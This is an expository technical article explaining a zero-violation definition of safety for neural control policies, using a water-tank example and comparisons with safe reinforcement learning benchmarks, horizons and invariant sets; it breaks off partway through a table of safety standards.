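# Defining a control policy as safe when it violates no constraint in any scenario of its environment model

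## The definition and a small example

A control policy is a rule that turns the current condition of a machine or process into a command, such as how hard a pump should run or how much thrust each rotor of a drone should give. Increasingly, the rule is a neural network trained in simulation. This training usually rewards good results on average, so a policy can score well even if it occasionally flies the drone into a wall. A stricter standard counts a policy as safe only if it violates no constraint in any scenario that a model of its environment allows. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, computer scientists at Sapienza University of Rome, define this standard formally in *SMC-ES*, a July 2026 paper on training neural policies and testing them statistically. They add up a policy's constraint violations over a fixed number of time steps and require the total to be zero in every scenario.

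### The system and its policy

In a small example, the water level in a tank must stay between 2 and 8. The level is the state of the system, which is the information that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future behavior. The tank's state is a single number, x(t), where t counts time steps. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) models the state of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using twelve numbers for its position, attitude, and linear and angular velocities.

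Two things change the water level. A pump adds or removes an amount u(t), which is the action. Rain, leaks and consumption add or remove a further amount w(t), which no one controls, and this is the disturbance. The level at the next step is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The pump's policy is to move the water level x toward a target of 5 with the action u = 5 − x, but the pump can move at most 1 unit of water per step in either direction. At a level of 5.5, the action is −0.5. At 6.2, it is −1 because the full correction of −1.2 exceeds the pump's capacity.

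For a general system an arbitrary function φ, the state-transition function, replaces the sum, and the policy is a function π from states to actions. Feeding the policy's output back into the system gives the closed loop:

x(t+1) = φ(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

The function φ doesn't have to be written as a formula, and Curcio and colleagues compute it with a physics simulator. Their policies are neural networks, so choosing a policy means choosing the network's many numerical parameters. They require the policy to be deterministic, meaning the same state always produces the same action. Since φ is also deterministic, all the randomness in the closed loop comes from the starting state and the disturbances.

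### Scenarios and the environment model

A scenario is one starting state x₀ and one complete sequence of disturbances w = (w(0), w(1), w(2), …). Together they determine the closed loop's trajectory, which we can work out by hand. Suppose the tank starts at 5.5 and the first five disturbances are +1.2, 0, −1.2, 0 and 0.

| Step t | Level x(t) | Pump u(t) | Disturbance w(t) | Next level x(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
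| 0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 6.2 | −1.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | +1.0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | +0.2 | 0 | 5.0 |

The level moves between 3.8 and 6.2 and finishes on target, so this scenario is harmless.

The environment model determines which scenarios can occur. *SMC-ES* defines it as a probability distribution over starting states together with a random process that generates the disturbances. The tank's model allows any starting level between 4 and 6. Each disturbance is −1.2, 0 or +1.2, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, independently at each step.

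Independence has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If a push of +1.2 can occur at one step, whatever came before, then it can occur at every step, and the model contains a scenario in which the pushing never stops. From any starting level between 4 and 6 the pump's action brings the water to exactly 5, and the first push then lifts it to 6.2. From there on the pump removes 1 unit per step while the disturbance adds 1.2, a net gain of 0.2:

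x(n) = 6.2 + 0.2(n − 1), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

At step 10 the level is exactly 8.0, which is still within the limits. At step 11 it is 8.2 and the tank has failed. Under a constant disturbance of −1.2, the level falls to 2.0 at step 10 and 1.8 at step 11, so the tank fails at the same step.

The disturbances need not be independent, and for many systems it would be a poor assumption that they are. Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2021), in *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios*, describe a spacecraft autopilot, inspired by that of the Apollo lunar module, which turns the vehicle by firing jets. In their model, any jet may fail, but a failed jet always recovers within a given number of time units, and at most k jets are out of action at once. A sequence of faults that breaks these rules is outside the model, so losing control under it does not make the autopilot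 unsafe. Mancini and colleagues regard an explicit and precise definition of the legal scenarios, independent of how the system is built, as crucial for certification.

A rule of this kind would change the result for the tank without changing the pump, the policy or the limits. If admissible sequences could contain at most three pushes in a row in the same direction, the level would stay between 3.4 and 6.6 for as long as the pump ran.

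### Rewriting a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and reward, normally uses a different model of the environment, a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine a probability distribution over next states. In this form, a tank at level x under action u moves to x + u − 1.2 with probability 0.1, x + u with probability 0.8, or x + u + 1.2 with probability 0.1. Two runs from the same start under the same policy can differ, and the model has no separate variable that accounts for the difference.

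Any such process has an equivalent in which every transition is deterministic. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, build it from a function g(s, a, p) that takes the state, the action and a random number p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and returns the next state. If a state and action lead to s′ with probability 1/3 and to s″ with probability 2/3, g returns s′ when p is at most 1/3 and s″ otherwise. If the next state is a real number with a normal distribution and cumulative distribution function F, g returns F⁻¹(p), the value below which a share p of the distribution lies. For the tank, g can use a disturbance of −1.2 when p is at most 0.1, +1.2 when p is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Each disturbance keeps its original probability, so the rewritten tank model produces the same histories with the same frequencies.

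The next move is to make all the draws at the start. Ng and Jordan enlarge the state to (s, p₁, p₂, …), the ordinary state followed by an endless supply of random numbers, and each transition uses up one of them:

(s, p₁, p₂, …) → (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …)

The policy still receives only s, so its actions cannot depend on future draws. The only random step is now the choice of the first enlarged state, which consists of a starting state and a sequence of random inputs. Ng and Jordan call this first enlarged state a scenario, a word they take from stochastic optimisation. The method also works when the set of states is large or infinite. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the dynamics as X(n+1) = F(X(n), a(n), U(n+1)), with U uniform between 0 and 1, for states in any Polish space, a class that includes every ordinary space of real-valued vectors.

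Curcio and colleagues prefer the deterministic form because it makes the disturbances an explicit part of each trajectory, which they consider essential for recording failures. If a simulation ends in an overflowing tank, an engineer can reproduce the overflow exactly from twelve numbers, the starting level and the eleven disturbances. The engineer can also change the policy and test the new one under the same conditions. Ng and Jordan use this idea to search for good policies. They draw a batch of scenarios once and score every candidate on it, so that no candidate looks better merely because it was tested on easier scenarios.

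Replay needs a simulator whose random numbers can be set from outside. According to Ng and Jordan, most computer implementations meet this requirement once their random number generator is exposed, but a physical machine that experimenters reset to a chosen state does not readily meet it.

The same process can also have more than one g. For the tank, one could reverse the meaning of high and low draws whenever the pump is removing water. The probabilities would stay the same, but a recorded draw of 0.95 could then push the water level up under one policy and down under another, so comparing the policies on "the same" scenario would be much less meaningful. Ng and Jordan leave the choice of g to the user and generally prefer simple versions. Letting w(t) stand for a physical quantity, such as the amount of water that arrives, avoids this problem.

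### The definition in full

The definition gives each transition a reward r(x(t), u(t), x(t+1)), which measures how well the system is doing its job. For the same transition, a constraint c(x(t), u(t), x(t+1)) measures how far the system is from breaking a rule, and its value must not exceed zero. The tank has two constraints, x(t+1) − 8 for the upper limit and 2 − x(t+1) for the lower. At a level of 8.2, the first is 0.2, which is a violation, and the second is −6.2.

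For a policy π, a scenario (x₀, w) and a horizon of H time steps, Curcio and colleagues then form two sums, each over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1:

J(π, x₀, w, H) = Σ r(x(t), π(x(t)), x(t+1))

C(π, x₀, w, H) = Σ max{0, c(x(t), π(x(t)), x(t+1))}

J is the total reward. C is the violation cost, in which the maximum with zero stops a comfortable margin at one step from cancelling a violation at another. With several constraints C is a list of totals, one for each, and all of them must vanish. The design problem is to choose the policy's parameters, and a number γ, so as to

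- maximise γ, subject to
- J(π, x₀, w, H) ≥ γ for every (x₀, w) in the environment model, and
- C(π, x₀, w, H) = 0 for every (x₀, w) in the environment model.

The last line is the zero-violation standard, and a policy that satisfies it is safe under the definition. The line above it makes γ a guaranteed minimum for the total reward, which the policy reaches even in its worst scenario. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor, which reinforcement learning often writes with the same letter.) The best safe policy is therefore the one with the highest total reward in its worst scenario.

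The tank illustrates both conditions. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the new level and 5, and the horizon is ten steps. If one tank starts a step with more water than another, the pump's action never leaves it with less, so at every step the constant upward push produces the highest level possible in any scenario and the constant downward push produces the lowest. After ten steps these extremes are 8.0 and 2.0, so the violation cost is zero in every scenario and the policy is safe. The same two scenarios also give the lowest reward. Their distances from the target are 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 3.0, which add up to 21, so the policy's guaranteed minimum is γ = −21. Without disturbances the total is 0. With a horizon of eleven steps, the constant push has a violation cost of 0.2, so the same policy is unsafe.

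The requirement does not depend on how probable a scenario is. *SMC-ES* writes (x₀, w) ∈ Env for a scenario that the environment model permits and (x₀, w) ∼ Env for one drawn from it at random, and the definition uses the first. Curcio and colleagues use random draws only later, when they test a policy and obtain a weaker, statistical statement about it.

Keeping the constraints out of the reward is also a deliberate choice. Reinforcement learning researchers often make safety part of the reward. Curcio and colleagues ran their experiments on standard simulated walking robots, whose usual reward includes a bonus for every step spent in a healthy posture. With that bonus, a policy that falls loses reward but can make up for it by running fast enough. Curcio and colleagues removed the bonus from the training reward and made the healthy posture a constraint, so a single fall in any scenario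 disqualifies a policy, however fast it runs.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo study a variant in which the starting region is not fixed. They keep the requirement of zero violation cost and the guaranteed minimum reward, but also look for the largest region of starting states from which a policy can satisfy them. They use "safe operating region" to mean a set of scenarios in which the policy satisfies the constraints. For the tank, the search would be for how far beyond the range from 4 to 6 the starting level could lie.

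### What a scenario can contain

In the tank example, the disturbance w(t) is only water, but it can also represent the modelling errors, external perturbations, sensor noise and actuator faults that Curcio, Cao and Caccamo list.

Actuator noise is the easiest to include, since it only changes the command before it reaches the machine. In one set of experiments, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci add a random error to each command, with a standard deviation of 1% of the actuator's range, and multiply each sensor reading by 1 + w, where w has a standard deviation of 0.01.

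The definition can cover sensor noise, even though the policy's input is the state x(t) itself, by including the sensor reading in the state. The tank's state then consists of two numbers, the true level and the latest reading. The policy uses only the reading, and φ computes the next reading from the true level and the disturbance. If the true level is 6 and the gauge shows 5.5, the pump removes 0.5 instead of the 1 it would remove with an accurate gauge.

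Faults are discrete events. In *System Level Formal Verification via Model Checking Driven Simulation*, Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2013) number them, using 0 for a step on which nothing happens and positive integers for events such as a sensor failure or a change in a system parameter. The model can then restrict sequences of events by limiting the number of failures within a period, setting a minimum time between failures, or requiring a repair within a certain time.

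If a robot carries an unknown load from beginning to end, its mass varies between scenarios but not within one, so the mass can be part of the starting state, as a component that φ does not change. If the load shifts halfway through, the shift is a disturbance. Robotics researchers already vary masses and friction between simulated training runs, a practice called domain randomisation, in the hope that the policy will work on a real machine that matches none of the simulations exactly. The zero-violation standard requires a violation cost of zero for every mass in the environment model, combined with every starting position and every sequence of faults. A policy that is safe under a model with few scenarios may therefore fail under one with more.

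### The finished policy and the learning process

The definition does not require safety during learning, because the violation cost is evaluated only for the final parameters. A policy may flood the simulated tank ten thousand times during training and still satisfy the definition. Curcio and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which means avoiding failures while a policy is still learning, from safe deployment, which means ensuring that the finished policy meets its specification before it is used. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs safe exploration because its early mistakes damage real equipment. Learning in simulation avoids that damage.

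Learning a policy carefully does not guarantee that the result is safe. The best-known safe reinforcement learning algorithms keep violations below a threshold. Curcio and colleagues consider these algorithms effective for exploration but point out that their designers did not intend them to enforce zero violations.

### Where the ideas come from

Those algorithms mostly work with the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. The zero-violation standard also uses a cost separate from the reward, but requires the total cost to be zero in every scenario.

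The requirement that a policy be safe in every scenario is much older in control theory. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked when a controller can keep the whole trajectory of a system inside a prescribed "tube", one permitted set of states for each time step, under all possible disturbances and from all possible starting states. They contrasted this "worst case" approach with the usual one "on the average", and described the problem as a game in which Nature chooses each disturbance after seeing the controller's latest move. Seeing the move gives Nature no advantage against a deterministic policy known in advance, because Nature could compute every move beforehand and choose all the disturbances at the start. For the tank, with a tube that runs from 2 to 8 at every step, their requirement is therefore the same as the zero-violation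 standard. They used no probabilities and assumed only that each uncertain quantity lies in a known set. The environment model in *SMC-ES* does contain probabilities, but they affect the standard only by determining which scenarios are possible.

*SMC-ES* takes the idea of a scenario as an object to generate, store and replay from more than a decade of work at Sapienza on verifying existing systems. Mancini and colleagues (2013) describe a scenario as "just a finite sequence of disturbances". Their method returns PASS if no admissible sequence up to the horizon violates the property under test, and otherwise FAIL with a counterexample. For a fuel control system, their disturbance model produced about 4 million sequences. *SyLVaaS* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2016) offered the preparation of such verification campaigns as a web service and worked with models of up to 35,641,501 scenarios.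 Every scenario can be checked only when the set is finite, and even the tank has 59,049 different disturbance sequences in its first ten steps.

In *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) moved from checking a given design to finding one. They combined simulation with automatic search and random testing, and applied the method to an industrial model of 1,276 equations. *SMC-ES* extends that method to neural networks, which have far more parameters to choose.

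## Adding up violations over a finite horizon

Under a constant upward push, the violation cost for the tank's upper limit, c = x(t+1) − 8, builds up as follows around the moment of failure:

| Step t | Next level x(t+1) | c | max{0, c} | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Because the count starts at t = 0, a horizon of H = 10 ends with the row for t = 9. The sum excludes the starting level x(0) because this constraint depends only on the level after each transition. This omission is harmless for the tank, since every starting level is between 4 and 6. If the starting state may be unsafe, the sum needs one more term. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) includes a separate cost for the initial state.

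### Why safe steps earn no credit

Without the clipping at zero, the eleven values of c under a constant push run from −1.8 to 0.2 and add up to −8.8. That total looks like a wide margin, although the tank has overflowed. It would stay at or below zero through step 19, when the water is at 9.8 and has been over the limit for nine consecutive steps. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) makes the same objection to limits on an episode's total cost: an episode can stay within the limit despite a dangerously large cost at one step if the costs at the other steps are small. The paper adds up only the amount by which each state's cost exceeds a threshold, as *SMC-ES* does with its constraints.

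Clipping also fits how people usually think about safety rules. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which a lower value no longer makes the system usefully safer. A tank at level 5 complies with the upper limit no better than a tank at level 7. An engineer who wants extra margin can lower the limit to 7.5 or reward the policy for staying near the target.

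Satisfying one constraint also cannot make up for violating another. At a level of 8.2, the tank's two constraint values would add up to −6.0 without clipping. With clipping, they give the vector (0.2, 0), which fails because one component is not zero. In some of their experiments, Curcio and colleagues combine a speed limit with the healthy-posture constraint. A robot that exceeds the speed limit once by 0.3 gets the vector (0.3, 0) and fails, even if it stays upright throughout.

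Since no component can be negative, adding them together would lead to the same conclusion about whether the policy is safe. Keeping them separate lets the engineer see which rule the policy broke and avoids adding quantities with different units, such as meters per second and degrees.

### The sum, the maximum and the count

Let c(t) be the value of one constraint at step t of one scenario. Three tests then give the same answer:

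- the sum of max{0, c(t)} over the horizon is zero;
- the largest value of c(t) is at most zero;
- the number of steps with c(t) > 0 is zero.

Nonnegative numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero, and max{0, c(t)} is zero exactly when c(t) ≤ 0. The sum is therefore zero exactly when c(t) ≤ 0 at every step. Under the same condition, and only then, the largest value of c(t) is at most zero and the number of violations is zero. Because the three tests are equivalent in each scenario, they are also equivalent as tests of whether a policy is safe in every scenario.

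Belzner and Wirsing use the sum of violations, which is zero exactly when no state in the episode violates the requirement. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the maximum, because limiting the largest violation is equivalent to enforcing safety at each state. The common benchmarks count unsafe steps.

The agreement ends as soon as something goes wrong. Here are three ways for the tank to overflow:

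| Levels above the limit of 8 | Sum of violations | Largest violation | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 once | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 8.2, then 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8.1 six times | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

Which of these is worst depends on what is around the tank. A floor drain might handle six small spills but not one large one, and a chemical that is harmless for a minute may be harmful after six. Ray and colleagues hold that equal total costs typically correspond to equal risk. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, disagree because a summed cost treats infrequent severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, averaged over episodes.

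This dispute does not affect whether a finished policy is accepted under the zero-violation standard, since all three overflows fail. But it does affect how failing policies are ranked, and much of training consists of comparing them. If a change to the policy brings a single overflow down from 8.6 to 8.1, the count stays at 1, whereas the sum falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A learning algorithm that receives only the count cannot detect this improvement. Belzner and Wirsing similarly point out that the count is more informative than a single yes or no for the whole episode. The maximum also measures severity, but improving any step other than the worst leaves it unchanged.

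Gradient-based training also favors smooth functions, and max{0, c} has a kink at zero. In their software, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace it with the softplus function, (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κc)), where a larger κ gives a closer fit. At c = 0 the softplus equals (log 2)/κ, or about 0.07 for κ = 10, so even a trajectory without violations has a positive total, and they have to treat a small positive value as zero. A final check of the policy can avoid this by using max{0, c} instead.

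### Discounting

Reinforcement learning often multiplies the cost at step t by β^t, with β between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less. This does not change which policies pass, because β^t is always positive. A discounted violation is therefore still positive, and there are no negative terms to cancel it.

With a positive budget, the choice between a plain and a discounted total matters a great deal. If a policy is unsafe on the last 30 of 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step counts as 1, its plain total is 30. With β = 0.99, its discounted total is about 0.0015, which is within almost any budget. Even the zero test needs some care, because a program that rounds small totals down to zero could let this policy through.

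Hao and colleagues use the same reasoning for a more elaborate sum. They convert each violation into a number between 0 and 1, discount it, and multiply it by a weight that shrinks with each earlier violation. If the system and the policy are deterministic, the total is zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint from the given state onwards. Any violation makes the total positive, because the earliest one adds a positive term, its weight not yet reduced, and no other term is negative.

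### A budget of 25 unsafe steps

The usual benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning allow some violations. Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. By default, a step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0. A policy complies if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit d chosen by the designer. In their experiments, they combine all safety requirements into one cost, so a step on which the robot breaks two rules has the same cost as a step on which it breaks one.

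In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues extended the suite and set the cost limit to 25 for all the safe learning algorithms they compared. Their velocity tasks reward a robot for running fast but impose a speed limit. According to the tasks' documentation, *Safe Velocity*, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds the speed limit by any amount, and 0 otherwise. The tasks use standard robots from the Gymnasium library, including the one-legged Hopper, for which the simulation library EnvPool lists a maximum of 1,000 steps per episode.

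A budget of 25 permits speeding on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Because the budget applies to the average across episodes, a policy would also comply if it had no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in a tenth.

The Ant task uses a four-legged robot with a speed limit. PPO, a common algorithm that ignores the limit, broke it on an average of 944 steps per episode. Among the algorithms that stayed within the budget, CUP earned the highest average reward, 3,297, with 23.56 unsafe steps per episode. Its policy is therefore the best for this task under the benchmark's rules, even though it is unsafe under the zero-violation standard.

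Curcio and colleagues report no violations for their Ant policy and a reward of 3,016, about 9% less than CUP's. The true gap may be smaller, since their figure is a statistically verified minimum and CUP's is an average. On the Swimmer task, their policy again had no violations and reached a reward of 157.55, while the best algorithm within the budget averaged 109.34. Avoiding every violation does not always reduce reward, at least when the competing methods have not found the best policy either.

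A few of the policies that Ji and colleagues tested also had an average cost of zero. Because costs cannot be negative, this means that no test episode contained a violation, up to rounding. It is still weak evidence that a policy is safe in every scenario, because each average covers only ten test episodes for each of several random seeds.

### Requirements that need extra state

The clipped sum can directly express any rule that can be checked on a single transition. The constraint takes the old state, the action and the new state, so it can limit a temperature, a distance, a motor command or the change in speed from one step to the next. Avoiding collisions is a typical example. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes this constraint as neither cumulative nor probabilistic, since a single collision makes the task fail irreversibly.

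*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative constraints, which limit a sum or an average over time. Cumulative constraints suit rules that permit temporary exceedances. Some studies also turn strict limits on voltage or a battery's state of charge into cumulative constraints because these are easier to handle, but the resulting policy may exceed a limit meant to hold at all times.

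A cumulative requirement can still fit the zero-violation form if the state contains a record of what has happened so far:

| Requirement | Addition to the state | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pump at most E units of water in total | The amount e pumped so far | e − E at every step |
| Keep the average speed over H steps at or below v | The sum z of all speeds so far, and a clock | z/H − v at the last step, 0 before |
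| Reach a goal by step H | A marker g that changes from 0 to 1 on arrival and stays there, and a clock | 1 − g at the last step, 0 before |

Suppose the tank starts at 5.5 and the upward push never stops. The pump moves 0.5 units in the first step and 1 unit in each of the next nine, for a total of 9.5 units after ten steps. With E = 9, the policy fails, even though every command was within the pump's capacity and the water stayed within its limits.

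When a constraint limits an average, clipping must come after averaging. A vehicle that drives at speed 6 and then at speed 2 has an average speed of 4, which satisfies an average limit of 5. Clipping each step separately would give a violation of 1 on the first step, and so would enforce the limit at every step instead of on the average.

The model needs these additions to calculate the cost, but the policy need not receive them. The policy may do better with them, and some training methods include the remaining budget in its input.

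The deadline in the last row is necessary because a requirement to reach the goal "eventually" cannot be violated within H steps. A robot that has not arrived by then might still arrive later.

### Between two samples

The sum covers only the sampled states, but a physical system moves continuously between them. Suppose each step of the tank lasts an hour, the level starts at 7.4 and the pump removes 1 unit evenly over the hour. If a push of 1.2 arrives entirely in the first half hour, the level at that point is 7.4 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 8.1, and the tank has overflowed. By the end of the hour the level has dropped to 7.6, so the recorded violation is zero.

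Simulated robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. EnvPool lists a "frame_skip" of 4 for the Hopper, so each action lasts four steps of the physics simulation. A constraint checked only after each action misses the three states in between.

One remedy is to have the simulator store the highest level reached during each step and apply the constraint to that value. Another is to tighten the limit. If the level cannot change faster than L per hour, it needs at least 2a/L hours to rise by a above the higher of two readings and fall back. Between readings Δ hours apart, it can therefore exceed the higher reading by at most LΔ/2. In the example, the level rises at up to 1.4 units per hour and falls more slowly, so with hourly readings this excess is at most 0.7. Requiring every reading, including the first, to stay at or below 7.3 would rule out an overflow between readings.

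### Episodes that end at the first failure

Many simulators stop an episode when the robot falls, so the sum may have fewer than H terms. The zero test still works as long as the sum includes the transition into the fallen state. If the program stops before recording that transition, the total omits the fall.

Early stopping makes the size of the cost much less informative, however. If each fall costs 1 and ends the episode, a fall on the third step costs the same as a fall on the 900th. A robot that fell in every episode would have an average cost of 1 and would easily satisfy a budget of 25. The model can avoid this by making the fallen state permanent and assigning a cost of 1 to the fall and every step after it. With a horizon of 1,000, falling on the third step then costs 998 and falling on the 900th costs 101. Either fall still makes the policy unsafe under the zero-violation standard,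 but the later one now has a lower cost, which a learning algorithm can use as a sign of improvement.

The reason an episode ends also matters. OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, reports separately whether an episode "terminated" or was "truncated" by a time limit. Reaching the time limit is not a violation, and termination may not be one either, since a task can also end because the robot has reached its goal.

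### Ten steps, eleven and twelve

Once the horizon H exceeds ten steps, the tank's largest violation cost in any scenario grows quickly, from 0.2 at H = 11 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 at H = 12. In general, it is 0.1k(k + 1) at H = 10 + k, or 11 at H = 20. The policy, the pump and the disturbances are the same throughout. At H = 11, only two of the 177,147 possible disturbance sequences cause a failure, eleven upward pushes and eleven downward pushes, but either one makes the policy unsafe under this definition.

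Each additional step adds zero or more to the total violation, so the total never falls as the horizon grows. A policy that is safe over a horizon H is therefore also safe over every shorter one. Each policy has a longest safe horizon, which is ten steps for the tank's policy and may be infinite for others.

Some tasks have a natural horizon. A spacecraft's descent or a batch in a chemical reactor ends after a roughly known time, and H only has to be long enough to include it. A water tank runs for years, so a horizon of ten steps is arbitrary. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) claims that the constraints of a real control task always have an infinite horizon, because such tasks continue without termination. This claim seems right for the tank but too strong for the descent.

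The horizon also limits what we can conclude from a result. Curcio and colleagues write that their policy for the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, "guarantees that the Humanoid agent never falls regardless of its initial state". That guarantee is statistical, and "never" can only mean within the horizon they tested.

### Safe now but already doomed

A short horizon is dangerous because a failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If a wall is 30 meters away, the car will hit it whatever the driver does. With full braking, it hits after two seconds, so the violation cost over a one-second horizon is zero.

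Hao and colleagues describe this difference with two sets. The safe set contains all states that satisfy the constraints now. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy will also satisfy them at every later step. The car's state is in the safe set but not in the feasible set of any policy.

With disturbances, "doomed" has the weaker meaning that, whatever the policy does, some permitted sequence of disturbances leads to a violation. A tank at level 7.9 is within its limits, but the pump can remove at most 1 unit and a push can add 1.2, so no policy can rule out a level of 8.1 at the next step. Xiong and colleagues call such states "potentially unsafe" and find them by working backwards from the end of the horizon. At the last step, the states to avoid are those that violate the constraint. One step earlier, they also include any state where every available action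 could lead to one of those, and so on back to the start. A safe policy exists exactly when the starting state is not among the states to avoid at the first step.

For the tank, suppose the levels from 5 − r to 5 + r are exactly those from which some policy can guarantee a given number of further steps without a violation. To guarantee one more step, the pump must first bring the water to within r − 1.2 of the target, so that a push in either direction leaves it in this range. The pump can move the level by 1, so the new range extends r − 1.2 + 1 = r − 0.2 on either side of the target. Each extra step therefore narrows the range by 0.2 at both ends, as long as r is at least 1.2.

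| Steps still to come | Levels from which some policy can guarantee safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| 9 | 3.8 to 6.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| 11 | none |

The last line follows because the two pushes can carry the water to points 2.4 units apart, and the range from 4 to 6 is 2 units wide. With this pump, therefore, no policy can guarantee eleven steps from any level. The simple policy from the tank example guarantees ten from every level between 4 and 6, so no other policy can do better. At H = 10, searching for a larger safe starting region would not extend it beyond the range the model already allows.

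The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can keep the system within its constraints forever, here under every permitted disturbance. The kernel is empty for the tank with pushes of 1.2, even though the safe set runs from 2 to 8. For systems without disturbances, Yang and colleagues call the corresponding set the maximum endlessly feasible region and prove that it contains exactly the states from which some policy satisfies the constraints at every future step.

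### Making a finite guarantee permanent

An invariant set, which the controlled system never leaves once it is inside, can remove the dependence on the horizon. Suppose the disturbances in the tank are at most 1.0 in either direction instead of 1.2. With the same policy, the range from 4 to 6 is then invariant:

- If 4 ≤ x(t) ≤ 6, the pump can make the full correction u(t) = 5 − x(t), so x(t) + u(t) = 5.
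- Therefore x(t+1) = 5 + w(t), which lies between 4 and 6 because w(t) lies between −1 and 1.

Every start in the model lies in this range, so the water stays there at every step and the violation cost is zero for any H. The full range from 2 to 8 is also invariant, because at level 8 the pump removes 1 unit and a disturbance can add at most 1 unit. The viability kernel is therefore the whole safe set with disturbances of 1.0, but it is empty with disturbances of 1.2.

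Hao and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their proof about the discounted sum, the feasible set of a policy is invariant. If the policy never violates a constraint from a given state onwards, it never violates one from the next state onwards either. Any other invariant set of the same policy that contains only safe states lies inside the feasible set.

An invariant set is useful even when the system does not start in it. Suppose a policy has zero violation cost over H steps in every scenario, and every scenario ends at step H inside a set of safe states that is invariant under all disturbances the model permits from then on. The policy is then safe at every horizon, because it violates no constraint in the first H steps and the state stays in the invariant set afterwards.

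For example, suppose a storm pushes the tank by up to 1.2 for the first ten steps, and no later push exceeds 1.0. The finite test shows that the level stays between 2 and 8 throughout the storm. This whole range is invariant under pushes of up to 1.0, so the tank never overflows or runs too low afterwards. The end condition can also be included in the violation cost by adding a constraint at the last step that is positive if the final state lies outside the invariant set.

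Model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, has long used this device, called a terminal constraint. In Yang and colleagues' emergency braking task, a controller without one plans five steps ahead. Its plans satisfy the safety constraint within those five steps, but it starts to brake too late. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can, and a violation is already unavoidable. A longer planning horizon or a suitable terminal constraint can prevent this.

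Sometimes an invariant set exists only in an enlarged state. For example, if the tank receives at most three pushes of 1.2 in a row in the same direction, its level stays between 3.4 and 6.6. That range alone is not invariant, because another upward push at 6.6 would raise the level to 6.8. However, a fourth upward push in a row cannot occur in the model. If the state also records the number n of consecutive pushes in the same direction, there is an invariant set in which the level is at most 6 + 0.2n after n upward pushes and at least 4 − 0.2n after n downward pushes.

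Such sets are easy to guess for a tank. For larger systems, Yang and colleagues regard finding the largest one as an open problem, because exact methods scale poorly and neural network approximations often lack formal guarantees. A smaller set is enough for a permanent guarantee if every scenario ends inside it, and engineers can look for one with tools such as barrier certificates.

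## Every scenario, most scenarios, or the average

Over eleven steps, the tank's policy is unsafe because of two disturbance sequences, one of eleven upward pushes and one of eleven downward pushes. Each has a probability of 0.1¹¹, so the violation probability, the chance that a random scenario has a violation cost above zero, is 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The violation cost is 0.2 in both cases, so the expected cost is 4 × 10⁻¹². If operators reset the tank every eleven steps and each step lasted an hour, the policy would violate a constraint about once in 60 million years.

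This policy would count as safe under most safety standards in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several of them and warns that "different safe-RL papers solve different problems".

### Five standards

Let C be the violation cost of a scenario drawn at random from the environment model, let d be a budget, and let ε be a small probability. The table lists the standards from strictest to loosest. In its last two rows, C counts unsafe steps and d is 25, as in Safety-Gymnasium.

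| Standard | Formula | A policy that meets it but fails the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario | C(π, x₀, w, H) = 0 for every (x₀, w) ∈ Env | |
| Almost every scenario | P(C > 0) = 0 | A pump with a fault at one exact water level |
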